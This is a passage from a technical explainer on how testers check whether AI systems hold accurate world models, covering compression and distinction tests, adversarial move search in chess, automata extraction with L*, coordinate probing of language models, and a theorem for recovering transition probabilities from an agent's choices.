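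Neither test is enough on its own. The Connect-4 guesser passes the compression test perfectly because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall is 0. The program that reverses every move fails the compression test. The histories R and RRL both end in room 2, but the program accepts only L as the next move after R and only R after RRL.

The tester also has to define the state correctly. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of 10 million chess games, includes in the state whose turn it is, which castling moves remain available and whether a pawn can capture en passant. Two games can reach the same arrangement of pieces, but if a king has moved and returned in one of them, only the other still allows that player to castle. A tester who compared only the pieces would wrongly mark down a model that predicts differently after these two games.

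### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested the method on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They used the start and end points of real taxi rides from 2014 to make three training sets. The first contained the shortest route between each pair of points. The second contained the shortest routes after the team had randomly lengthened streets to imitate traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks, compared with 2.9 million sequences in the shortest-route set. The training data did not include a map. Each sequence listed only the origin, the destination and then the turns, as compass directions such as N or SW.

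The models looked excellent at first. On pairs of points that were not in its training data, the shortest-path model produced the true shortest route 97% of the time. Linear probes could also read the taxi's current intersection from each model's internal activity in more than 90% of cases. The new tests gave a different picture:

| Training data | Next-move test | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
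|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The state here is the current intersection and the destination. The random-walk model almost always distinguished different states, but in half the cases it treated two routes to the same state differently.

The team also drew the map that each model's routes implied. Their method kept the real intersections and added a false street only when real streets could not account for a route. The random-walk model's map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers across other streets. As a control, the team inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

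Finally, they introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one that still left a way to the destination. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training data | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
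| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

When the team chose the legal turn that the model considered least likely, the random-walk model's score at 75% fell further, to 0.51. The detour results matter most for anyone who wants to use these models for navigation. A driver who misses one turn in ten would get almost no use from the shortest-path model, even though it scored perfectly on the next-move test.

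### Othello games and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two Othello models that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, 0.65 for distinction precision and 0.27 for distinction recall. With random detours on 10% of moves, 97% of the first model's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the second's.

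A model of expert play could fail the compression test even if it represents the board correctly. Two openings that reach the same board may come from players of different strength or style, in which case the best prediction of the next move depends on the history. Such a model also gives low probabilities to legal blunders, so the tester will count it as rejecting legal moves. This may explain part of the championship model's score of zero. It doesn't explain the detour result, because that test required only legal moves, and the model usually made an illegal one before the game ended.

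The team also tested chatbots on puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. The state is the set of arrangements that fit all the statements so far. For the compression test, they gave a model two different lists of statements that left the same arrangements open, then asked whether each of five further statements was possible. The model failed if any of its answers differed between the two lists. Task accuracy is the share of puzzles that a model solved when the statements left only one arrangement.

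| Model | Task accuracy | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle but was consistent for only about a fifth of states. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores say little about current ones. They are also easy to misread. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent. It will then contradict itself on $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of statements, and the chance that it agrees with itself on all five is

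$$0.82^5 \approx 0.37.$$

A model can therefore have a compression score of 0.37 and still be right about nine statements in ten. The test is meant to be strict, but its score is not the share of the puzzle the model has learned.

### What was inside the taxi model

The random-walk model's results are puzzling, because a system with a very poor map should not be able to tell different places apart so well. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged the same model's internal activity over many visits to each intersection to get a typical pattern for each one. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time by matching new activity to these patterns.

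They then checked whether the model used this information. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination but needed different moves to reach it. While the taxi was at one, they replaced the model's pattern for that intersection with its pattern for the other. On average, the probability of the correct move from the other intersection rose from 10.0% to 56.9%. For 94% of the intersections they could test, that move became the model's top choice in more than half of the trials. In 89.2% of cases, probes could also identify where each legal turn would lead, including turns the taxi did not take.

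The map was therefore good, and the failures came mainly from errors in tracking the taxi's position on it. The model packs about 4,500 intersection patterns into a small part of its internal activity, so the patterns overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can dominate, and the model proposes a turn that is legal at that other intersection. Many of these errors are harmless, because intersections with similar patterns tend to allow the same turns. Serious errors were most common late in long rides when the destination was still far away, which the training data hardly included. Destinations in the map-drawing experiment were typically 32 moves from the start, compared with 9 in the training rides.

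The compression test had the same weakness. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which failed. In all 146, the model's activity at the end of both histories identified the correct shared intersection. The model had recognised the two situations as the same place, and the disagreement arose later, during the continuations. To confirm this, they fixed 60 pairs of histories and changed only the destination:

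| Moves to the destination | Typical length of continuation | Compression | Illegal moves per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.983 | 0.06 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.933 | 0.11 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 0.700 | 1.18 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 0.400 | 4.45 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 0.167 | 9.18 |

Part of this fall comes from the longer continuations. A pair fails if the model rejects any move in 30 continuations, and continuations of 85 moves offer five times as many chances to fail as continuations of 17. If the risk per move had stayed the same, the score would have fallen from 0.983 to about $0.983^5 \approx 0.92$. It fell to 0.167, so the model must also have become much less reliable per move, as the rate of illegal moves shows directly.

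The repair experiment gives weaker support. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct position signal during the tests, compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691 and success on detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. Many detours still failed, so either the repair was imperfect or something besides lost position also caused failures.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City", but that conclusion no longer holds for the random-walk model. Their measurements are still correct, since the model does produce inconsistent continuations and break down under heavy detours. A tester without access to the model's internals could also have found a strong hint of the explanation by moving the destination closer, which raises the score to almost 1.

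Even after the reply, the original verdict of a poor map still holds for the other two models. The position patterns were reliable for only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy version, and almost none of their rides passed the heavy detour test. Linear probes had read the current intersection from both models in over 90% of cases, so the information was present in some form. But when Beckmann and colleagues edited the shortest-path model's activity along the directions such a probe used, the next move changed as intended only about a fifth of the time.

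The compression test can also be too generous. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller model on random walks and tested it throughout training. After 200 of 300,000 training steps, it scored 0.404, although only 1.8% of its rides kept to real streets. It made much the same errors after both histories. A compression score is therefore informative only alongside a measure of whether the system can do the task.

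### Choosing legal moves that cause errors

Random histories may miss a system's weak points. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) search for them deliberately in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They object that the results of the compression and distinction tests depend on an arbitrary threshold. Their test uses only the model's top choice. A model is sound if that choice is legal after every legal history, so one counterexample is enough to show that a model is unsound.

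In one study, researchers trained 24 chess models and played against them as White. Their strongest attacker chooses the legal move that leads the model to give the highest probability to any single illegal reply. The models trained on the larger datasets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games, but none of the 24 was sound.

How often the models made illegal moves depended heavily on the opponent. One model, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when White played the moves that the model itself would have chosen, 67% when White played random legal moves, and 97% against the strongest attacker. A model trained on 16 million human games failed in a little over 38% of games against the same attacker when the games began with openings from its training data. When they began with 60 random moves, 30 by each player, the rate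 rose to 86%. Many models' performance also collapsed once a game exceeded 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, although the rules of chess hardly depend on the length of the game.

The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and it cannot detect one kind of ignorance. The corridor program that always reverses the last move is sound, because no legal history can make it predict an illegal move. Its ignorance shows up only in a test that compares continuations.

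Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the board from the models. An attacker that tried to confuse the probe was often no better at forcing illegal moves than a harmless opponent. When it did force one from the model trained on 10 million random games, in about 86% of cases the move was also illegal on the board that the probe read. They conclude that the boards the probes found had little influence on the models' moves. In the taxi model, by contrast, edits to the encoded position changed the next turn. The two studies are hard to compare because the chess probes read only the last layer of the network, while the taxi edits worked best about a quarter of the way through.

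### Language models trained to plan

All the models above except the chatbots learned from moves alone. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) started with Gemma 2, a Google language model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on plans for two sets of tasks, stacking blocks and flying packages between cities. As in the Manhattan study, some models learned from random walks and others from efficient plans. A third group learned from random walks that never returned to an earlier state.

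Nearly all the plans these models wrote were valid and reached their goals. The team then ran a much stricter form of the next-move test. They stopped each plan at a random point, listed every possible next action and checked whether the model gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one.

| Training plans | Blocks | Packages |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% |
| Random walks without repeated states | 36% | 33% |
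| Efficient plans | 9% | 4% |

The models trained on efficient plans could therefore write an almost perfect plan while ranking many invalid actions above valid ones. Probes still distinguished valid from invalid actions almost perfectly in every group. These models' probabilities evidently reflect which action a good planner would take next, so a valid but pointless action gets almost no probability. A tester with only the outputs would have wrongly concluded that the models contained no information about which actions were valid.

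A good score on this test did not predict success on harder problems. The block-stacking models had trained on three to five blocks, and the team tested them on six to ten. The random-walk models, which had ranked actions best, reached no goals. The models trained on efficient plans reached 59% of goals with six blocks and 6% with ten. The random walks in the training data were at most five actions long, so longer plans may have been too unfamiliar. In Manhattan, by contrast, random walks produced the most robust model. Broad training data seems to help a model learn which moves are legal, but reaching a distant goal is a separate skill.

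### What a tester has to report

Two testers can give the same system very different compression scores, so a score is of little use without the settings behind it. The threshold has the largest effect. Vafa and colleagues repeated their Manhattan tests with smaller samples at four thresholds:

| Threshold | Compression, shortest paths | Compression, random walks | Distinction recall, random walks |
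|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At a very low threshold, the model accepts nearly everything, so histories look alike whether they lead to the same state or to different ones. Vafa and colleagues correctly point out that the random-walk model is imperfect at every threshold, but someone who saw only the results at 0.0001 would think far better of it than someone who saw only those at 0.1. A tester should fix the threshold in advance and report both tests at several values.

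The length of the continuations matters almost as much. The random-walk model scores 100% for compression when the tester compares only the next move, but about 50% when the tester compares complete routes. The number of continuations per pair also matters, since each one is another chance to find a disagreement. If a system chooses its moves partly at random, the tester should report how. When Balogh and Jelasity let their chess models pick among their four most likely tokens, the strongest attacker's success rate against the model trained on human games rose from about 38% to 65%.

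Finally, the tester has to state how far the test cases differ from the training conditions, including the length of the histories, the distance to the goal and the number of detours. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better "detour robustness" on the shortest-path data after training a model to predict several tokens at once. Its detours occur on 1% of moves, and even the original shortest-path model completed 69% of its routes at that rate. "Detour robustness" can also refer to tests with detours on 75% of moves, where the original model completed no routes.

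Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) used the 75% rate in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. They trained new models on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. A standard model scored 0.65 for compression and completed 85% of routes with detours. A model that also learned to predict its own next internal state scored 0.71 and completed 95%. A third model, which learned to predict several future tokens jointly, scored only 0.32 for compression but completed 87% of routes, slightly more than the standard model. The two measures can therefore rank models differently.

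Beckmann and colleagues ran the original compression test on the released versions of the first two models and obtained scores of 0.523 and 0.556. Both were more than 0.12 below the original team's scores, whereas the new training method had raised the score by only 0.06.

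## Rebuilding the system's picture of the world from its answers and choices

The compression and distinction tests can show that a system's picture of the world is wrong without showing what that picture is. A tester can sometimes use the system's outputs to reconstruct the states, transitions or map that would explain them, as Vafa and colleagues did for Manhattan. The system's mistakes are the places where the reconstruction differs from the real world.

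### Recovering a machine from yes-or-no answers

In 1987 Dana Angluin published a procedure called L\*, which reconstructs a world with finitely many states from the answers to two kinds of question. In a membership question, the tester gives a sequence of moves and asks whether it is allowed. In an equivalence question, the tester presents a complete conjecture about the states and transitions and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, the reply must include a counterexample, a sequence that the conjecture gets wrong.

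Take a corridor with only two rooms. Room 1 allows only R and room 2 only L, so the legal walks are R, RL, RLR and so on. The tester doesn't know this and proceeds as follows:

1. Ask about the empty walk and each single move. The empty walk and R are legal, but L is not, so L must lead to a different state from the start. Ask about LL and LR, which are also illegal.
2. Make a conjecture. So far two states, "legal" and "illegal", explain every answer. In this conjecture R always leads from "legal" back to "legal".
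3. Ask whether the conjecture is right. It isn't, and the counterexample is RR, because the second R runs into a wall.
4. Find the mistake. The conjecture treated R as leading back to the starting state. But a further R is legal at the start and illegal after R, so these are different states. Add R to the table as a beginning and also as a continuation.
5. Fill in the new cells and make another conjecture. This one is right.

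The finished table shows whether each beginning is legal, alone and with R added:

| Beginning | Nothing added | R added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty walk | Legal | Legal | Room 1 |
| R | Legal | Illegal | Room 2 |
| RL | Legal | Legal | Room 1 |
| L, LL, LR or RR | Illegal | Illegal | Beyond a wall |

Beginnings with identical rows lead to the same state. The procedure took eleven membership questions and two conjectures. Its continuations tell states apart, as the separating sequences do in the distinction test, but L\* finds them without the true map. The tester supplied the names in the last column, because L\* finds the states but not what they represent.

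Worrell (2017), in *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries*, gives an upper limit on the work. If the smallest correct machine has $m$ states, there are $k$ possible moves and the longest counterexample has $\ell$ moves, a refined version of L\* needs at most

$$m^2(1 + k) + m \log_2 \ell$$

membership questions and $m$ conjectures. The five-room corridor has six states, counting the one beyond the walls. With counterexamples of up to eight moves, 126 questions are enough. For a street map with 4,580 junctions and eight directions, the limit is about 189 million.

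*A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that Angluin's original version of the procedure works, and notes that later versions can recover worlds with probabilistic transitions. But a tester who puts the questions to a learned system recovers the corridor as the system has learned it, so if the system wrongly accepts RR, the reconstruction will have no wall there.

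### Replacing the teacher who knows the answer

Neural networks provide no direct way to check whether a conjecture matches their behaviour on every possible sequence. Membership questions alone can't establish this, because many different machines fit any finite set of answers. The usual substitute, described in *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025), is to test the conjecture systematically against the system and treat any disagreement as a counterexample.

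Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, worked out what random testing can guarantee. Before accepting conjecture number $i$, the tester checks it on

$$q_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\eta} + i \ln 2\right)$$

random sequences, rounded up. The probability of ending with a conjecture that disagrees with the system on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of sequences is then at most $\eta$. For a 1% error rate and a 5% risk, the first conjecture needs 369 checks and the tenth needs 993.

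This guarantee covers only sequences drawn the same way as the checks. Angluin also considers a system that accepts exactly one string of $n$ binary digits. In the worst case, finding that string with membership and equivalence questions takes $2^n - 1$ attempts, or 1,048,575 for twenty digits. A tester using random checks would almost certainly approve the conjecture that the system rejects every string. That conjecture is wrong about only one string, but that string may be what the tester most needs to know about.

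### Perfect scores and false email addresses

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav applied L\* to recurrent networks, an older kind of sequence model that reads one item at a time and updates a list of numbers after each one. They answered the membership questions by running the network. To look for counterexamples, they built a second, rougher machine by grouping the network's internal states, and compared it with the conjecture. Where the two disagreed, they ran the network to see which was wrong.

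The method worked well on networks that had learned simple rules. On seven standard practice languages, which need at most five states, it recovered the correct machine in under two seconds each time. It was also tested on 54 networks trained on random small machines, with a limit of 30 seconds per network, and recovered exactly the intended machine in 36 cases.

The method was also good at exposing networks that only seemed to have learned their rule. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that this network also accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which contain no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds, which isn't surprising, because a random string of letters, digits, dots and @ signs rarely resembles an email address.

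But the method did not yield a usable picture of the email network. After 178 seconds, L\* produced a machine with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training examples. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could describe what the network had learned.

The search for counterexamples used internal states, so someone who has only the outputs cannot run it. But once someone has found "25.net", anyone can confirm the mistake by giving that string to the network. A tester without internal access could look for similar errors by making small changes to valid addresses, such as deleting the @.

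Later researchers extended the approach to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer and extracted a machine from the imitator. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) objects that such a machine describes the imitator, and extracts one directly from the transformer instead. The objection is fair, because an error in the imitator's machine could come from either network.

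A chatbot may also answer the same question differently on different days, and Weiss and colleagues warn that L\* does not tolerate noise. A single inconsistent answer can make two rows that should match look different and add a state that doesn't exist. The tester can reduce the problem by asking each question several times and taking the majority answer.

### Mapping the Earth one point at a time

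Some pictures of the world are easier to recover, because the tester already knows how to arrange the answers. The 2025 post *how does a blind model see the earth* asked language models about points of latitude and longitude across the globe. The prompt told the model to answer "Land" or "Water" and nothing else. The author compared the probabilities of the two words,

$$P(\text{land}) = \frac{p_{\text{Land}}}{p_{\text{Land}} + p_{\text{Water}}},$$

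and used the result to shade one point on a map. Most of the maps had a point every two degrees, which makes 180 × 90 = 16,200 questions. All the maps together cost about $100.

Alibaba's larger Qwen 2.5 models produced better maps. The smallest model, with 500 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), described the whole planet as land. A model three times as large placed more land in the north-east than in the south-west. At 7 billion parameters, rough versions of the Americas and Oceania separated from Eurasia, and larger models added Africa and South America. Size was not the only factor, since a version of one Qwen model that Alibaba had adapted for programming produced a much worse map than the ordinary version.

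Each answer came from a separate conversation, so the models had no access to the map they were producing. This makes a coherent coastline better evidence than a map drawn on request, which might copy a familiar drawing. Some readers suspected that the models had memorised tables of coordinates. The author replied that the smaller models produced large, smooth blobs of land, whereas memorised locations would probably have appeared as spots around cities. This is a good reason to think that the smaller models had learned something about which points are near each other. It is weaker evidence about the largest models, whose sharp coastlines could come from either memorised coordinates or that kind of learning.

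A bad map is harder to interpret than a good one. One commenter pointed out that a person could draw a good world map from memory and still struggle with questions about coordinates. Another had asked GPT-4 in 2023 to draw countries using computer code, and thought the drawings showed more geographical knowledge than the coordinate maps did. A third tried the method on the Mandelbrot set, a shape defined by a short formula, and GPT-4o produced only a crude outline. To find out whether the system lacks the knowledge missing from its map, the tester needs to ask in another form, such as whether someone who travels 500 miles west from Paris ends up on land.

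The author deliberately gave no accuracy scores, preferring to look at the maps. A score would have to allow for three things. First, about 71% of the Earth's surface is water, so a model that always answers "Water" gets 71% without knowing any geography. Second, points on an even grid of degrees are closer together near the poles. A point at 80° north represents only about 17% as much area as one on the equator, so the tester should weight each answer by the cosine of its latitude. Third, the grid is coarse, with points two degrees apart, or about 220 kilometres at the equator. Many of the models failed to separate Madagascar from Africa, but the channel between them is only about two grid points wide at its narrowest.

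For Claude and most Gemini models, the author had no access to probabilities and asked each question four times instead. With four answers, the estimate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so some of the speckling on those maps comes from the measurement. The formula also ignores every answer except "Land" and "Water". If a model gives "Land" a probability of 0.03, "Water" 0.01 and other words the remaining 0.96, the map shows 75% land, although the model would usually say something else.

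All the models in the post date from 2025 or earlier. The method still works on newer models, but many of them reason at length before answering, so a tester should record whether they did. If a model works through the geography first, its answers reflect what it can infer as well as what it can recall immediately.

### Building a space from judgements of similarity

Colours have no coordinates that a tester could ask about in the same way, but a tester can ask how different two colours are and look for an arrangement that fits the answers. If $d_{ij}$ is the difference the system reports between items $i$ and $j$, the tester chooses positions $x_i$ that make

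$$\sum_{i<j}\left(d_{ij} - \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert\right)^2$$

as small as possible. This technique is called multidimensional scaling. Abdou and colleagues used the internal activity of language models to compare colours, whereas this method needs only the models' answers.

Suppose a system rates red and yellow, yellow and green, green and blue, and blue and red as 1 apart, and the two remaining pairs as 1.4 apart. No arrangement along a line fits, because three steps of 1 from red to blue would put them 3 apart, not 1. A square fits almost perfectly. The answers imply that the system arranges these colours in a ring, even if it never describes them that way.

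The ring does not show which colour is which. Swapping yellow and blue leaves all six distances unchanged, so a system that called bananas blue and the sky yellow could produce the same arrangement. Judgements about more colours would make the arrangement less symmetrical, but the tester should also ask a few direct questions, such as what colour a ripe banana is.

The same method can recover a map from distances between cities, although the map may be rotated or mirrored. The method also lets the tester check whether the answers are consistent. If a system puts Paris 880 kilometres from Berlin, Berlin 520 from Warsaw, and Paris 1,600 from Warsaw, no map can fit its answers, because the route through Berlin would be 200 kilometres shorter than the direct one.

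The number of questions grows quickly with the number of items. Thirty colours make 435 pairs, and 1,000 objects make 499,500. Another common method is to show three items and ask which is the odd one out. This avoids interpreting numerical ratings, but thirty colours make 4,060 possible questions and 1,000 objects make more than 166 million, so testers have to use a sample.

### Why a choice fits many beliefs

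A robot or game-playing program may not answer questions, so the tester has to rely on its choices. These depend on both what the system is trying to achieve and what it has learned. If an agent in room 3 of the corridor moves left, it may be heading for room 1, or it may be heading for room 5 and have learned the controls backwards.

The same problem arises with probabilities. Suppose an agent decides the most it will pay for an umbrella by multiplying the chance of rain by the harm of getting wet. An agent that puts the chance at 0.2 and the harm at 10 will pay up to 2. An agent that puts the chance at 0.8 and the harm at 2.5 will also pay up to 2, so we can't tell them apart by offering umbrellas at different prices.

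The statistician Leonard Savage showed in the 1950s how a richer set of choices could separate beliefs from aims. For example, the tester can offer each agent a choice between a prize if it rains and the same prize if a fair coin lands heads. The agent that puts the chance of rain at 0.2 should choose the coin, and the other agent should choose rain. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency rules acts as if it were maximising expected value under a single set of probabilities. He had to assume that a prize is worth the same whether or not it rains, which is false for a farmer who needs money most in a drought.

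Richens and colleagues point out two reasons why Savage's result is of limited help in checking what an agent has learned. Most current AI systems break the rules of consistency, and the probabilities that fit an agent's choices may have nothing to do with its environment. It may even be possible to find beliefs and aims that fit an agent acting entirely at random.

Inverse reinforcement learning, a set of methods for working out an agent's aims from its behaviour, usually assumes that the agent's environment is known. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) instead used tasks with known goals to infer what people believed about the effects of their actions, assuming they acted almost as well as those beliefs allowed. In the corridor, if the tester has told the agent to reach room 5 and it moves left from room 3, the more likely explanation becomes that it believes the controls are reversed.

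### Goals that force the agent to bet

Richens and colleagues also fix the goal, but they assume that the agent is competent, not that it has beliefs. They prove that its choices must then reveal the true transition probabilities to within a fixed error.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can always see the current state. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. The goal's depth, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent always picks the same action when given the same goal and history.

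Competence means that for every goal up to depth $n$,

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1 - \delta) \times P(\text{best possible agent succeeds}),$$

where $\delta$ is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must succeed at least 45% of the time.

Suppose the tester wants to know the probability that R leads from room 2 to room 3 on the slippery floor, where the true value is 0.9. The agent starts in room 3 and has to do one of two things:

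- move left first, and then have at most $k$ of ten attempts to move right from room 2 succeed;
- move right first, and then have more than $k$ of the ten succeed.

The agent can always walk back to room 2 for another attempt, but it can't influence whether the attempt succeeds. Its first move is therefore a bet on the number of successes. The tester raises $k$ one step at a time and notes when the agent changes its bet.

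| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | Right |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | Right |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Left |

A perfect agent switches bets at $k = 9$, so the tester estimates the probability as 9/10. An imperfect agent could make the wrong bet at $k = 9$ only if its failure rate were at least 46%, because the worse option has little more than half the better one's chance of success. The tester doesn't need to watch the ten attempts, because the agent's first move shows which bet it chose. Repeating the procedure for each state, action and possible result gives the whole table of transition probabilities.

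This is another form of Savage's choice between rain and the coin. Both bets lead to the same success, so the agent's only reason to prefer one is that bet's higher chance of succeeding.

### How accurate the recovered model must be

The switching point $k^*$ cannot be far from the middle of the distribution. With $N$ attempts, of which $X$ succeed, competence implies that

$$P(X \le k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta} \quad \text{and} \quad P(X \ge k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

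For a perfect agent both limits are 1/2, so $k^*$ is the median. For $\delta = 0.1$ they are about 0.47. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, then gives

$$|k^* - NP| \le \sqrt{\frac{NP(1-P)}{1-\delta}},$$

where $P$ is the true transition probability. The goal consists of the first move and two sub-goals for each attempt, so its depth is $n = 2N + 1$. Dividing by $N$ gives the bound in the theorem:

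$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.075 when $P = 0.5$. When $P = 0.01$, the bound falls to about 0.015, but this is larger than the probability itself.

These are worst-case limits, and for a given case the tester can work out the possible switching points exactly. A depth of 101 allows 50 attempts. If $P = 0.5$, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ has to switch at exactly 25, so the estimate is correct. If $P = 0.01$, the chance of no successes in 50 attempts is $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$, so the agent bets on "at most 0" from the start and the tester's estimate is zero. An agent with $\delta = 0.1$ would not be forced to bet otherwise until it had 75 attempts, which requires a goal of depth 151. The method can therefore miss a robot's knowledge that it drops one glass in a hundred, and an agent that knows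 nothing about this risk can still count as competent.

Greater depth makes up for a high failure rate. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$ may do only a tenth as well as the best possible agent. At that failure rate, the error for $P = 0.5$ could be as large as 0.22 at depth 101, but is at most 0.022 at depth 10,001. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that achieves long sequences of sub-goals, even at a low rate of success, must have learned an accurate model.

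They take this as an answer to Brooks's claim that intelligent behaviour needs no model of the world. It is a good answer for agents that are competent at these goals, but the goals are strange. Few people would ask a household robot to ensure that at most 25 of its next 50 attempts at something succeed. The proof needs only a small set of such goals, and Richens and colleagues think other sets of tasks would probably work too. Until someone identifies such a set among ordinary tasks, a robot's ability to cook and clean does not show that it meets the theorem's conditions.

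### A test on twenty states

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities for some settings.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
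|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

More experience helped at every depth. Greater depth helped at first but made almost no difference beyond 100, probably because by then the method was recovering the agent's estimates accurately and the remaining errors were in those estimates.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still fairly accurate because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging for testers, who will rarely find an agent that is competent at every goal.

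The method used only the agents' choices, but the agents planned with an explicit model that their designers had built in. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model that an agent uses, but it did not test the theorem's implication that agents built without a model develop one.

### What it means for a policy to contain a model

Richens and colleagues say that recovering the transition probabilities from a policy does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. An enormous table listing the right first move for every goal would also satisfy the theorem, since one could work out the probabilities from its entries.

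The either-or goals in the proof are largely questions in another form. Choosing between "at most 8" and "more than 8" amounts to saying which is likelier, so it is not surprising that an agent that always chooses well has this information. The result is still useful to a tester because it turns a question about probabilities into a choice that a system without language can make, and it shows how many good choices are needed for a given accuracy.

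Richens and colleagues also describe a version for recovering what the agent believes. The tester assumes that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, rather than in the real environment. If the agent thinks that R works only 70% of the time, it will switch bets at 7 instead of 9, and the tester recovers 0.7. This version requires less consistency than Savage did, but it assumes that the agent has a model, so the tester can't use it to prove that there is one.

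When the recovered value is wrong, the agent may have learned the wrong probability, or it may have learned the right one and miscalculated the bet. Its choices alone don't show which. This problem is especially likely with language models, because a tester would have to describe the goals in words and the model would have to do the arithmetic. Asking the model directly how often R fails would help separate the two explanations.

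The recovered table also leaves out some facts about causes. Suppose the state includes a barometer reading and the weather. The table can give the probability that a low reading and a storm occur together at the next step without showing that the weather moves the needle rather than the reverse. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can be optimal for every goal in one environment without knowing which causes which, but would need to know more to cope with changes to the environment itself.

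### Agents that look only one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better for agents that are optimal only at goals they must achieve with their next step.

The proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects. If every button on a machine gives a green light with probability $P$, an agent that wants a green light does equally well whichever button it presses. Its choice is optimal for any $P$ between 0 and 1, so nobody can work out $P$ from it. Any pattern of short-sighted choices is compatible with an environment like this, so such choices never narrow the range of values a transition probability could have.

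One-step goals can still give a ranking of actions. If an optimal short-sighted agent presses the left button to get a green light, the left button must be at least as likely as the right one to produce it. A tester can use one-step goals to learn whether the agent picks the better action, but not how much better that action is.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and can always see the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

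If the agent acts at random, the tester looks for the value of $k$ where one first move becomes more probable than the other. This works only if $\delta$ is below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always has at least half the better bet's chance of success, so it could have a failure rate of 1/2 while revealing nothing. The new bound for $N$ attempts is

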